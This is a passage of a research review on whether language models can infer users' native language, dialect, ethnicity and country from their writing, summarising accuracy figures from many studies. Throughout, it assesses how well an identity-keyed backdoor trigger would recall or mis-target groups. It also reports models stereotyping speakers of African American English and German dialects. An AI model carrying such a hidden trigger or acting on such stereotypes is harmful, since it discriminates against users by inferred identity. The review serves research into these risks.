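Editing protects a writer only from models that receive the edited version. Someone who asks a chatbot to correct a rough draft gives it the unedited text.

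### Scientific abstracts over three eras

*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (Utami and Sasano, 2026) tested models on more fluent writers, using the titles and abstracts of 1,200 published computational linguistics papers. It divided the papers into three periods: up to 2015, before Google's neural machine translation; 2016 to 2022, before GPT-4; and 2023 to 2025. Each period had 50 papers for each of eight groups: American English, British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

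Two open-weight models were tested both few-shot, with a handful of worked examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning on 1,600 abstracts from a broader archive of scientific papers.

| Accuracy (%) | Up to 2015 | 2016–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, few-shot | 37.8 | 18.1 | 14.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B, few-shot | 30.4 | 25.8 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 72.8 | 65.0 | 63.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B, fine-tuned | 71.8 | 62.8 | 59.0 |

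Without fine-tuning, Qwen was barely better than chance on recent papers, mostly because it called nearly everyone American. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on those papers from 14.5% to 63.3%.

For the fine-tuned models, most of the decline in accuracy came before chatbots. The drop after 2015 was statistically significant for both models, but the further drop after 2022 was not. Gemma's second drop may be smaller than the table shows. The table gives its overall accuracy for 2023–2025 as 59.0%, but its results for the eight groups average 61.5%, and the two figures should match because the groups are the same size.

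Utami and Sasano attribute the decline to writing tools, starting with machine translation, that push everyone towards the same English. They acknowledge that the topics of papers also changed, and they describe no masking of topic words, so the models may have had fewer topical hints in later years. An abstract about parsing Japanese, for example, is a strong hint about its authors' native language.

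The fine-tuned Qwen still identified most Chinese papers in the last period but missed most Japanese ones. It found 86% of the Chinese papers, down from 92% in the first period, and 88% of the papers it labelled Chinese were Chinese. Its recall for Japanese papers fell from 72% to 30%. Utami and Sasano suggest that Chinese researchers use Chinese AI tools, which may change their English in a different way, but they have no data on which tools the researchers used.

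Qwen's recall for Korean papers rose from 76% to 98%, but its precision fell. It labelled about 106 of the 400 recent papers as Korean, and only 49 of them were.

#### Rewriting the abstracts

Utami and Sasano also had Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o revise the abstracts, using three prompts that ranged from light proofreading to a fuller rewrite. No model classified text that it had revised. On papers from before 2016, the fine-tuned Qwen's average F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.46 after GPT-4o's revisions and to 0.37 after Gemma's. These drops were larger than the change between the first period and the last. On recent papers, Qwen's F1 fell from 0.62 to about 0.40 after revision by either model.

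After GPT-4o revised the recent abstracts, Qwen's recall for Chinese fell from 86% to 55%, while its precision stayed at about 89%. Qwen missed more of the Chinese papers but was no more likely to mistake other papers for them. A backdoor with this recall and precision would miss many of its targets without reaching many more outsiders. The later section on precision discusses what such figures mean when the target group is a small share of users.

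Utami and Sasano regard these drops as an upper limit on the effect of current AI use, because real authors revise selectively and some don't use AI at all. The classifiers had also trained on unrevised abstracts, so training on revised ones might recover some of the lost accuracy.

#### Inferred labels

Utami and Sasano inferred authors' native languages from their workplaces and names rather than asking them. They looked up where each author worked, then had a small Qwen model guess the two likeliest countries of origin from the author's name. They accepted a country only if the workplace matched one of the guesses, and used a paper only if its first, second and last authors all had the same country. They then took that country's main official language as the native language.

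This procedure excludes a Chinese scientist at an American university, and probably an American with a Chinese name. The remaining papers come from teams whose names and workplaces all point to one country, which may make them easier to classify than papers by international teams. The "Chinese" results are about people with Chinese names who work in China. Utami and Sasano checked the labels by hand and judged almost all of them correct, but they could not tell from a manual check what language someone grew up speaking.

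### Short and informal texts

An exam essay contains far more text than most questions to a chatbot. In Zhang and Salle's test, GPT-4's accuracy rose with length until about 1,250 characters, or roughly 240 words. The GPT models often refused to guess when given fewer than 100 characters. Uluslu and colleagues found that the accuracy of the two Llama models often rose sharply between 50 and 150 words.

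In *Cross-Genre Native Language Identification with Open-Source Large Language Models*, Nicholls and Alperin (2025) studied Reddit comments, which are closer to chat in style. They joined comments by the same author into longer texts and masked nouns that could reveal the author's country. Accuracy improved as the texts grew to about 1,200 tokens, or several hundred words. At that length, Llama 3.1 8B scored 46.3% zero-shot on six groups and 78.7% after fine-tuning on TOEFL11 essays, so much of what it learned from formal essays also worked on casual comments. A version trained on Reddit comments by native speakers of five languages scored 92.0% on Reddit and 93.8% on TOEFL11 essays by speakers of the same languages.

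Llama 3.1 8B was also tested on separating native from non-native speakers, which a hidden trigger would need to do to avoid activating for native English speakers. Its zero-shot accuracy was 50.8%, no better than chance. Fine-tuning raised this to 98.7% on the long texts. The fine-tuned model scored 87.6% with only 150 tokens and 75.0% on 100 short essays from another collection.

These labels are also approximate, because they came from the country tags that users display beside their names. Many of the comments came from forums about European countries, and the Llama models may have seen some of the comments in training.

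There is less evidence on chat messages. In one test in *Native Design Bias* (2024), a model guesses from a single prompt whether the writer is a native English speaker, then carries out the task with that guess in mind. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (2026) uses conversations written by a language model that imply the user's first language without stating it. The model was told to include enough evidence for an evaluator to infer the language, so real chats are probably harder. Kimi K2.6 successfully inferred English proficiency in real conversations, but this is weak evidence that models can infer native language, because proficiency is much easier to judge than which language someone speaks at home.

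A backdoor could combine evidence across the messages in a long conversation, much as Nicholls and Alperin joined comments together. But it would then miss people who ask one short question and leave.

### Second languages other than English

Goswami and colleagues tested learners of three other languages. The last column shows the score from always choosing the largest group.

| Accuracy (%) | Possible native languages | GPT-4, zero-shot | GPT-4, fine-tuned | Largest group |
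|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 14 | 31 | 79 | 16 |
| Norwegian | 10 | 52 | 92 | 13 |
| Portuguese | 5 | 45 | 86 | 27 |

Zero-shot GPT-4 did worse than a conventional classifier trained on part-of-speech patterns, which scored 66%, 76% and 59%. After fine-tuning, GPT-4 did much better than the classifier on all three languages. A writer's native language evidently leaves traces in languages other than English too, but GPT-4 had learned less about how foreigners write them. The test sets were small, at about 100 to 250 texts each, so the exact figures are uncertain.

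Many users will write to a chatbot in their native language. A model needs none of these methods to recognise that a message is in Korean.

### From native language to nationality

Even a correct guess about a writer's native language can leave many possible nationalities. Spanish is an official language of about twenty countries, and Arabic of more than twenty. German speakers may be Austrian or Swiss, and French speakers may come from Belgium, Canada or West Africa. TOEFL11 gives each of these languages a single label, so a model can score perfectly even if it can't tell Mexicans from Spaniards or Egyptians from Moroccans.

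Some countries pose the opposite problem because their citizens have many native languages. The Reddit data labelled users as Indian without recording which language they spoke, so Nicholls and Alperin counted either Hindi or Telugu as correct when they tested models trained on TOEFL11. A backdoor aimed at Indians would need to recognise speakers of many more languages, and would still miss Indians who grew up speaking English.

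Native English speakers' writing has no traces of a foreign first language, so only differences between varieties of English, which the next section covers, could distinguish an American from an Australian by style. On the recent abstracts in Utami and Sasano's study, the fine-tuned Qwen identified only 28% of the British papers, and Gemma identified 16%.

Native language is a better guide to nationality when most of a language's speakers live in one country, as with Japanese. Even then, native language reflects where and with whom someone grew up, which a change of citizenship does not alter. A Japanese-born American citizen may still write English with traces of Japanese, while the American grandchild of Japanese emigrants may have a Japanese surname but no such traces. A backdoor that required both a Japanese name and traces of Japanese would exclude the grandchild but still activate for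 the naturalised citizen.

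## What do models do with dialect, and can they identify its speakers?

Language models treat people who write in a stigmatised dialect differently from people who write in a standard one, but this does not show that the models can identify those people. Most of the evidence concerns African American English (AAE), also known as African American Vernacular English, which many African Americans speak and which has its own consistent grammatical rules. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) gives the example "he be walking to school", which means that he regularly walks to school. Speakers may also leave out a form of "to be", as in "she fun".

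### Matched guise probing

Sociolinguists have studied attitudes to dialects since 1960 with the matched guise technique, in which listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) describes a 1999 version in which one person phoned the same landlords in three dialects. In mostly white areas, the caller got far fewer appointments when speaking African American English or Chicano English than when speaking Standard American English.

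Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted the technique to language models and called it matched guise probing. It starts with two versions of a tweet. One begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and ends "cus they be feelin too real". The other is a standard English translation, with "I am so happy" and "because they feel too real". The researchers put each version into an unfinished sentence, "A person who says [the tweet] tends to be", and record the probability that the model gives to possible next words, such as "lazy" or "intelligent". The prompt never mentions race. They then compare the two probabilities for each word and average the result over many tweets:

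association(word) = average of log [P(word | AAE version) ÷ P(word | standard version)]

If a model gave "lazy" a probability of 2% after the AAE tweet and 1% after the standard one, that pair would score log 2, or about 0.69. A positive score means the model links the word more with AAE than with standard English, and a negative score means the reverse.

Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 pairs of tweets, several prompt wordings and 12 models, from small versions of GPT-2 up to GPT-4. They also tested unrelated tweets in the two dialects, since people who speak differently may also write about different things, and got similar results.

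The adjectives came from a series of studies of Americans' racial stereotypes that began in 1933. The five that GPT-4 linked most strongly with AAE were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked about African Americans by name, its top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Hofmann and colleagues call the first set covert stereotypes and the second overt. The models' covert stereotypes were more negative than any found in the human studies, and most resembled the human stereotypes of 1933.

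In the employment experiment, the models matched writers of standard English with jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist, and writers of AAE with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. A job's association with AAE accounted for about 19% of the variation in job prestige.

In the criminal-justice experiments, a short text by the defendant was the only evidence. The models chose conviction over acquittal for 68.7% of AAE texts and 62.1% of standard ones. In prompts where the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose a death sentence over life for 27.7% of AAE texts and 22.8% of standard ones. These gaps of 6.6 and 4.9 percentage points are statistically very clear but much smaller than the contrast between the two lists of adjectives might suggest.

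Hofmann and colleagues also looked at human-feedback training, in which developers train a model towards answers that people rate highly. They compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with its successor GPT-3.5. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the overt stereotypes rose from −0.22 to 1.05, while that of the covert ones barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. The gap between them grew from 0.9 to 2.1 points. This comparison covers only one pair of models, which may differ in other ways too. Larger models showed less overt prejudice than smaller ones but more covert prejudice, even though they were better at processing AAE.

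### Newer models and side-by-side comparison

The penalty for AAE persists in newer models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. Every model rated AAE texts as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated, and all of these gaps were statistically significant. Every model also rated the writers as less hireable and the texts as angrier, but the hireability gap was significant for 14 models and the anger gap for only nine.

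Hofmann and colleagues gave models one text at a time, whereas an employer might ask a model to compare two applicants. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate the tweets in the same 2,019 pairs on 12 traits, first separately and then together. They measured the gap between paired ratings using Cohen's d, here the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

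When the models rated tweets separately, the gap for "articulation" was between about 0.59 and 0.69, in favour of standard English, and the gap for "determination" was below 0.2. When they rated both tweets together, most gaps grew, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. But some other versions of Llama showed smaller gaps in the side-by-side test than Llama 3.1 8B, the version used in the main experiment, so the size of the effect depends on the model.

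Kondapally and colleagues also found that telling a model which tweet was in AAE often increased the bias in side-by-side ratings. When models rated tweets one at a time, naming the dialect reduced the bias of Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3. Hofmann and colleagues found that models were more favourable when the prompt named the group, but their prompts named a race rather than a dialect. This difference may matter because developers may have trained models to avoid disparaging African Americans without doing the same for a named dialect.

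Kondapally and colleagues tried to train the bias away by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to give both tweets in a pair the score it had originally given the standard version. This reduced the gap for some traits and widened it for others.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared the effects of dialect and stated identity. In one set of prompts, the user said he was a Black, Singaporean or white man who worked as a sales executive. In another, the only cue was an instruction phrased in AAE, Singlish (a variety of English spoken in Singapore) or standard English. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, failed to complete the task more often when the user said he was Black than when he wrote in AAE. In most of these failures, the model asked for more information rather than refusing on principle. Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect avoids safety filters that an explicit identity sets off.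 But Gemma also seldom failed when the instruction was in standard English with no biography, so the improvement may come mostly from leaving out the biography. The experiment shows that a stated identity and a dialect cue can have different effects, but it used only one invented sentence for each dialect, so it is weak evidence about real speakers.

### German and Nigerian varieties

In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests with seven regional varieties, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German. They took 350 passages from Wikipedia articles in these varieties, translated them into standard German and showed ten models both versions as if two different people had written them. The models then assigned adjectives to the writers and made decisions about them, such as which to send to a recruitment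 stall for psychiatrists and which to a stall for farmworkers.

A score of 1 means a model always followed the stereotype, 0 means no overall tendency, and −1 means it always did the reverse. In the decision task, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on education, so it gave the dialect writer the less educated option about 95% of the time. This effect is far larger than in Hofmann and colleagues' courtroom experiments, possibly in part because the models always saw the two writers side by side and had to choose between them. As in the American study, naming the dialect usually made the bias worse.

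Bui and colleagues tested whether models penalise dialect only because it looks like text with errors. They randomly altered about half of the words in standard German text. Most models penalised the dialects more than this garbled text, so errors alone do not explain the effect. Hofmann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about AAE. Yet the scores differed little between German dialects, which suggests that the models may have recognised the text as dialect without distinguishing a Bavarian from a North Frisian. Bui and colleagues leave open whether models infer the specific group from the text alone.

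Abdullah and Orji's study gives more reason to think that models distinguish between dialects. It compared AAE, Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English with Standard American English, using 260 sentences in all four varieties and ten open-weight models. The prompts asked about a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. For neighbours, Pidgin raised the probability of "foreign" by 135%, while AAE's largest increase was 74%, for "shady". For tenants, Pidgin raised the probability of "corrupt" by 68%. Nigerian Standard English made negative words less probable overall than Standard American English did.

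These percentages make the effects look stronger than they are. Cohen's d, averaged over all the negative adjectives, was only 0.18 for AAE and 0.12 for Pidgin. Replacing "the person who likes red" with "the person who likes blue" changed the models' probabilities by nearly as much as changing the dialect did. Pidgin also raised the probabilities of both "loud" and "quiet" for roommates, which is hard to explain as a stereotype. The models were much worse at predicting AAE and Pidgin text than text in the two standard varieties, so some of the changes may be due to unfamiliar text. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, although two native speakers checked them.

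### Why a reaction is not an identification

Matched guise studies measure whether a model's answers change with dialect on average, over hundreds or thousands of texts, not how often the model could correctly name one writer's ethnicity. Suppose someone used Hofmann and colleagues' conviction experiment to detect dialect, treating every conviction as a sign of AAE. This method would correctly flag 68.7% of AAE texts but wrongly flag 62.1% of standard texts. On equal numbers of each, it would be right 53.3% of the time, barely better than chance. Combining many such signals would work better, but these studies do not build or test a detector that does so.

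A model can also penalise AAE without inferring the writer's race, because it may have learned that certain grammatical forms tend to appear near negative descriptions. Even the word "foreign" does not identify the writer as Nigerian. The most direct evidence on ethnicity is still from Tonneau and colleagues, whose Llama model recognised only about 15% of Black users when dialect was the only cue. Hofmann and colleagues cite studies in which people identified AAE speakers as Black more often than chance, but those people heard the speakers' voices.

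### Detecting the grammar of AAE

De Timmerman and colleagues tested whether models can recognise the dialect's features when asked. They took 100 segments of five conversational turns each from recorded interviews with AAE speakers. For each segment, they asked the models about five grammatical features, one at a time, and compared the answers with a linguist's annotations. The table shows averages over the five features, using the better of two prompts for each language model.

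| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Classifier trained on AAE interviews | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

With reasoning, Gemini found nearly every feature and made few false detections. Without it, Gemini tended to detect AAE grammar where there was none. With the other prompt, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini without reasoning were correct only 22 or 23% of the time when they detected a missing "-s", as in "when he come down here".

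These figures measure how well models detected grammatical features when given a definition and asked directly. All the segments came from interviews with AAE speakers, so the test does not show how often a model would mistake other people for AAE speakers. That could easily happen with a feature such as multiple negation, which is also common in other English dialects.

The models recognised AAE but used it less than its speakers did. When De Timmerman and colleagues asked the models to continue the same conversations, between 5.0% and 7.5% of the models' turns contained at least one of the five features, compared with 14% of the real speakers' turns. Gemini with reasoning, the best detector, used the features least.

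### Telling national varieties apart

*DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell one country's English from another's, the ability relevant to a trigger based on nationality. The researchers had language models write conversations in American English and convert them into eight other national varieties, following rules that native speakers had checked. The subject matter was the same in every version, so only vocabulary, spelling and grammar could reveal the variety. Seventeen models then chose which of the nine varieties each conversation was in.

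The strongest models identified the variety of English correctly about 70% of the time. The small Qwen3-8B scored about 33%, hardly better than always answering "British", which would have scored between 26% and 37% depending on the conversation's length. That score varies because a short conversation can fit several varieties, and the test accepted any of them. Models often mistook other varieties for American or British English. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the strongest models tested, recognised only 33% of Canadian conversations and called 31% of them American. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

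Fine-tuning raised scores considerably. After training on similar conversations, Qwen3-8B scored between 75% and 99% on new ones, depending on their length and on which features the researchers had changed. Because a model can learn the rules used to create artificial conversations without learning how people write, Oh and colleagues also tested it on real texts from the International Corpus of English. The table shows the percentage of texts from each country that Qwen3-8B labelled correctly.

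| | Before training, nine options | After training, nine options | After training, six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 11.2 | 28.2 | 46.5 |
| Indian | 44.1 | 89.7 | 96.9 |
| Irish | 31.2 | 29.2 | 75.8 |
| Nigerian | 27.3 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Philippine | 57.3 | 70.6 | 76.1 |
| American | 62.5 | 76.6 | 82.8 |
| Average | 38.9 | 58.3 | 72.7 |

Of the nine options, the model recognised Indian English most easily by far, but it missed almost half of the Nigerian texts. Many of its mistakes were between related varieties. It labelled 59% of the Irish texts Scottish, often because they contained "wee", which people use in both Ireland and Scotland. It also labelled 49% of the Australian texts British. Removing the British, Canadian and Scottish options improved the scores, but a chatbot's users include people from those countries.

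Even the nine-option scores may be too high for ordinary messages. Oh and colleagues removed texts with no dialect markers, which no model could classify by dialect. They also removed very short texts and those with obvious local references. All the texts except the American letters were transcripts of speech, which tends to contain more dialect features than formal writing. The scores also measure recall for each variety, so the 89.7% for Indian English is the share of Indian English texts the model identified and doesn't measure how often it would label other people's texts as Indian.

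A classifier trained on one kind of writing can fail on another. *DiaLLM* (2026) describes a classifier for English varieties that was trained on texts labelled for sentiment and sarcasm. It misclassified more than 80% of chatbot answers in British English as Australian.

Dialects of other languages can narrow down a person's region too. *INDIC DIALECT* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on dialects of Indian languages classified single sentences with an F1 of about 90%. All the fine-tuned models in the study outperformed zero-shot GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

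### The gap between dialect and ethnicity

Even a perfect dialect detector would make mistakes about ethnicity, because AAE speakers and African Americans overlap but are not identical groups, as *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) and *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) both point out. People also imitate the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues mention parodies of AAE on the web, and De Timmerman and colleagues note that much of the AAE in models' training data is performed rather than conversational.

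The tweets used in most of the American experiments can't show how closely dialect and ethnicity match, because nobody asked the people who wrote them their race. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* used census figures for the places where people tweeted to find language associated with African American neighbourhoods. According to Kondapally and colleagues, later researchers kept only the tweets that the statistical model classified as African American English (AAE) with 99.9% confidence, and paid people to translate them. The resulting pairs contain unusually clear examples of the dialect, and a typical message from an AAE speaker would probably contain weaker cues.

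People also speak differently to different listeners. AAE speakers may use more standard forms with a stranger or an interviewer who is not African American, so De Timmerman and colleagues used only interviews conducted by African Americans who were close to the speaker. Even so, 37 of the 100 segments contained none of the five features. People may write even more formally to a chatbot, but none of these studies measured this.

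These losses multiply for an identity-keyed backdoor. If half of a group's members wrote to chatbots in the dialect, and the model recognised it in 60% of their conversations, the backdoor would reach only 30% of the group. It would also activate for outsiders who use the dialect, even if the model recognised the dialect perfectly.

The same problem arises outside the United States. More than 40% of Germans speak a regional dialect, according to a survey cited by Bui and colleagues, but they seldom write it, although it influences informal chat messages. Some of these dialects also cross borders, since many Austrians speak Bavarian dialects and many Swiss people speak Alemannic ones. In Nigeria, one person may use Pidgin with friends and Nigerian Standard English at work. A backdoor that recognised Nigerians by their Pidgin would miss them when they asked a chatbot for help with a formal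 letter.

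## How well can a model work out a user's country from what they write about?

Language models can often tell where a person lives from mentions of a local shop, a currency or a school exam, even if the person writes flawless standard English. Two clear clues are usually enough. An open-weight model named the right country for about four in five users when given months of their real ChatGPT messages. A single conversation is much weaker evidence because it may contain nothing local.

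### Reddit profiles and their selection effect

Staab and colleagues ran the first broad test of this ability on PersonalReddit, their collection of 520 Reddit profiles. GPT-4 read all of an author's comments together and made three guesses about each of eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and birthplace. Its first guess was right for 86.2% of the location labels and 92.7% of the birthplace labels.

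Those percentages leave out most of the authors. The annotators added a label only when they could work out an answer, and the test used only the labels they felt fairly sure of.

| | Location | Birthplace |
|---|---|---|
| All profiles | 520 | 520 |
| Annotators proposed a label | 251 | 50 |
| Annotators were fairly sure, so the test used the label | 232 | 41 |
| GPT-4's first guess agreed | about 200 | 38 |
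| Agreement as a share of tested labels | 86.2% | 92.7% |
| Agreement as a share of all profiles | 38% | 7% |

GPT-4 may have been right about some of the other authors too, but nobody could check without labels. The test shows that when a careful reader could place an author, GPT-4 nearly always agreed with that reader. The 86.2% figure is far too optimistic as an estimate of a hidden trigger's recall, because recall depends on the whole target group, including everyone whose writing gives no clues.

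Even the 38% comes from favourable material, because Staab and colleagues took comments only from 381 forums that they expected to reveal personal attributes. The annotators also gave 73 of the 251 location labels the lowest difficulty rating, which mostly meant that the author had more or less said where they lived. But location guesses were free text and could be as specific as a city, so GPT-4 might have scored higher if it had needed only the country.

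Older and smaller models did worse than GPT-4. Across all eight attributes, GPT-4 scored 85.5%, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored 66%, and the 7-billion-parameter version scored 51%.

### Synthetic Reddit users

Staab and colleagues kept their dataset private because it describes real people. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) created a public substitute, SynthPAI, in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*. GPT-4 invented 300 people, and language models then played them in simulated Reddit threads. The models were told to write comments that strongly reflected the person's background without stating it. The dataset contains 7,823 comments. When 40 participants tried to tell its comments from real ones, they were right 51.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

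GPT-4 scored 80.0% on location and 88.0% on birthplace, about five or six points below its Reddit scores. Yukhymenko and colleagues say the scores are lower partly because real people often state outright where they live or how old they are.

Because the people in SynthPAI are invented, the human annotator's labels can be checked against their profiles. The labels matched 83% of the time, so about one in six was wrong. The Reddit annotators may have made mistakes at a similar rate. SynthPAI avoids mistaken labels by keeping only those that matched the profile, but this also removes the people whose comments mislead a careful reader, who are the ones a hidden trigger would be most likely to misjudge.

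The synthetic users' comments are also short, averaging 106 characters, and *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that these users have fewer and much shorter posts than real Reddit users. A model might do better on a real person who was just as cautious but wrote more.

### A thousand real ChatGPT histories

Zaman and Garimella provide the best evidence about chatbots. Their 1,057 users reported their own country of residence. The researchers did not select users for having written something revealing, although they did drop the tenth with the shortest histories. They gave the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B each user's messages, without ChatGPT's replies, and had it explain its reasoning in two or three sentences and name a country. The prompt did not list the four countries the users lived in, so the model could name any country.

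Given a user's whole history, Llama named the right country 81.1% of the time. Always answering "India", where 456 of the users lived, would have been right 43.1% of the time. The researchers also trained a conventional classifier on word frequencies, writing style and topics. Averaged over countries in proportion to their users, the F1 score was 0.86 for Llama, 0.52 for the classifier and 0.26 for always answering "India". The classifier seems surprisingly weak, since word counts alone should separate Brazilians writing in Portuguese from everyone else, so Llama's lead over it is weaker evidence of Llama's ability than the scores suggest.

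The F1 of 0.86 also overstates the model's performance. The study included no Americans, so when the model mistook a Nigerian for an American, Nigeria's recall fell but no country's precision did. Among real users, that mistake would also lower the model's precision for the United States. Accuracy is the safer figure because it counts every wrong answer equally.

#### More messages help, except for Brazilians

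The model guessed each user's country after reading the first 5% of their message history, then 10%, and so on up to the whole. Accuracy was 58.6% at 5%, 67.6% at 10% and 75.1% at 25%. The remaining three quarters added only six points. The table shows the percentage of each country's users whom the model placed correctly, and its last column shows the model's precision on full histories.

| | Users | First 25% | First 50% | Whole history | Precision |
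|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 456 | 85.1 | 87.9 | 95.2 | 88 |
| Brazil | 205 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 81.5 | 98 |
| Nigeria | 206 | 65.5 | 68.4 | 75.2 | 99 |
| Pakistan | 190 | 41.1 | 47.4 | 53.2 | 98 |
| All | 1,057 | 75.1 | 77.6 | 81.1 | – |

As the model read more of each user's history, the number of Brazilians it identified correctly fell from 193 to 167. Later messages in English may have reduced the share of Portuguese, or the model may have handled very long inputs badly.

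Zaman and Garimella stress that the model needed a median of only 5% of a user's history to settle on the right country. That median excludes the users whom the model did not eventually place correctly, about a fifth of the sample. With only the first 5% of each history, the model misplaced more than 40% of the whole sample.

#### Who the model confused with whom

The model's errors differ sharply between countries, which matters for a hidden trigger. The precision figures imply that it wrongly assigned about 59 people to India, roughly 10% of the 601 users who lived elsewhere. It wrongly assigned only two to four people to each of the other three countries, a false-positive rate below 0.5%. With these error rates, a trigger aimed at Pakistanis would miss nearly half of its targets but activate for very few of the Indians, Nigerians and Brazilians in the study. A trigger aimed at Indians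 would activate for almost all of them, but also for about a tenth of the other users.

Each of these false-positive rates comes from only three groups of outsiders. The study included no Bangladeshis to mistake for Indians or Pakistanis, no Ghanaians to mistake for Nigerians and no Portuguese to mistake for Brazilians. False positives are most likely among people who share a language, food and television with the country in question, so rates among a chatbot's real users could be considerably higher.

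According to the paper's summary, the model misidentified about half of the Pakistani users and a quarter of the Nigerians, often as American or British. The word "often" is missing elsewhere in the paper, which implies that all of these users were taken for Americans or Britons. That cannot be right, because the model misidentified 140 people from the two countries but guessed the United States or the United Kingdom only 113 times in the whole sample. It must have placed some Pakistanis and Nigerians in other countries, most likely India.

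#### Which clues the model used

Zaman and Garimella read 200 of the model's explanations for its guesses about country. It identified most of the Brazilians by their Portuguese. For the English-speaking countries, it used local vocabulary, currency and other regional markers. Without these, it tended to treat fluent English as American and advanced technical skill as Western, so it could mistake a Nigerian programmer who asked only about code for an American. A model's explanation may not reflect what produced its answer, but the pattern of errors fits this account.

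The researchers first tried to remove open self-description by having the same Llama model check every message and discard those in which users revealed their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, such as "As an Indian". The model's instructions did not mention place of residence. The paper's methods section describes the software that detects place names as a tool for a separate audit, but other passages describe it as part of the cleaning. Some messages naming a user's city may therefore have stayed in, along with the Portuguese. The 81.1% is best understood as accuracy on ordinary chats without the plainest self-descriptions, and accuracy from indirect cues alone could be lower.

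Smaller models were less accurate but still useful. In a preliminary check on 100 cases, Llama 3.1 8B got the country right 68% of the time, Mistral-Nemo 12B 72%, Qwen3 32B 77% and Llama 3.3 70B 83%. But across model families, larger models are not always more accurate. In broader tests of attribute inference, *On the Privacy of LLMs* found that Gemma-4-12B outperformed the larger Qwen3-14B, and that Llama-2-13B did much worse than several smaller models. Zaman and Garimella did not fine-tune any of their language models for the task. Fine-tuning greatly improved small models' guesses from names and from learners' English, so someone building a trigger might do better than these scores.

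### How much does one conversation reveal?

The 58.6% accuracy with 5% of a user's chat history is usually based on more than one conversation. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which appears to draw on the same donations, counts 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users, or about 160 each. Five per cent of an average history would therefore be about eight conversations, though a few heavy users probably raise that average. A backdoor in a model that keeps no memory between conversations would have less text from which to infer a user's country.

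Donors to these projects were also not typical of their countries. Half of the Indian users were 25 or younger, as were over half of the Pakistanis. *How People Use ChatGPT* limits its findings to active, digitally literate users who can be reached through Clickworker, the crowdworking platform that recruited the donors.

Before discarding any messages, Zaman and Garimella had Llama audit all 1.24 million and found personal information in 34.5% of them. On average, the first half of a user's history contained 52% of that user's revealing messages, so users revealed personal information at a nearly steady rate. Just over half of the revealing messages were about work or study, daily habits, or the user's mood and personality. About 11% concerned location and 2.4% concerned ethnicity or citizenship, or roughly 4% and 1% of all messages. Many people will therefore mention their country at some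 point over months of use, but most of their messages won't refer to it directly.

#### From no clue to two clues

Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, measured the effect of each clue separately. They tested newer models than Zaman and Garimella did, including Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Gemma 4. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote short English conversations with gaps, which the researchers filled with details from one of ten countries. A French user might mention buying a thermometer at Fnac.com or give a phone number in the form 01 23 45 67 89. The tested models had to infer the user's background.

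The models almost never named the intended country when every gap held a neutral phrase such as "an online platform". They were right about 80% of the time after one distinctive clue and almost always right after two. The number of clues therefore mattered far more than the rest of the conversation.

These clues were unusually good because the researchers chose shops, names and number formats specific to each country and checked them with people from there. The ten countries were also far apart culturally: Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. A mention of Flipkart, an Indian online shop, easily distinguishes an Indian from a Korean, but a preference for cricket or milky tea would not distinguish an Indian from a Pakistani.

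When a question contained no clues about the user, most models usually answered that the user's background was unknown, but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL named the United States 94% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter version declined to guess. If a trigger aimed at Americans relied on the larger model's guesses, it could activate for nearly everyone who asked a short, neutral question. Triggers aimed at other countries would not have this problem.

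#### Mental-health conversations

Realistic conversations can be very personal and still contain no sign of the user's country. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, sampled 240 people from an American health survey. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played each person in a conversation about their troubles, and GPT-5.4 played the chatbot. A separate run of GPT-5.4 then read the transcript and tried to infer 21 attributes, with up to three guesses for each.

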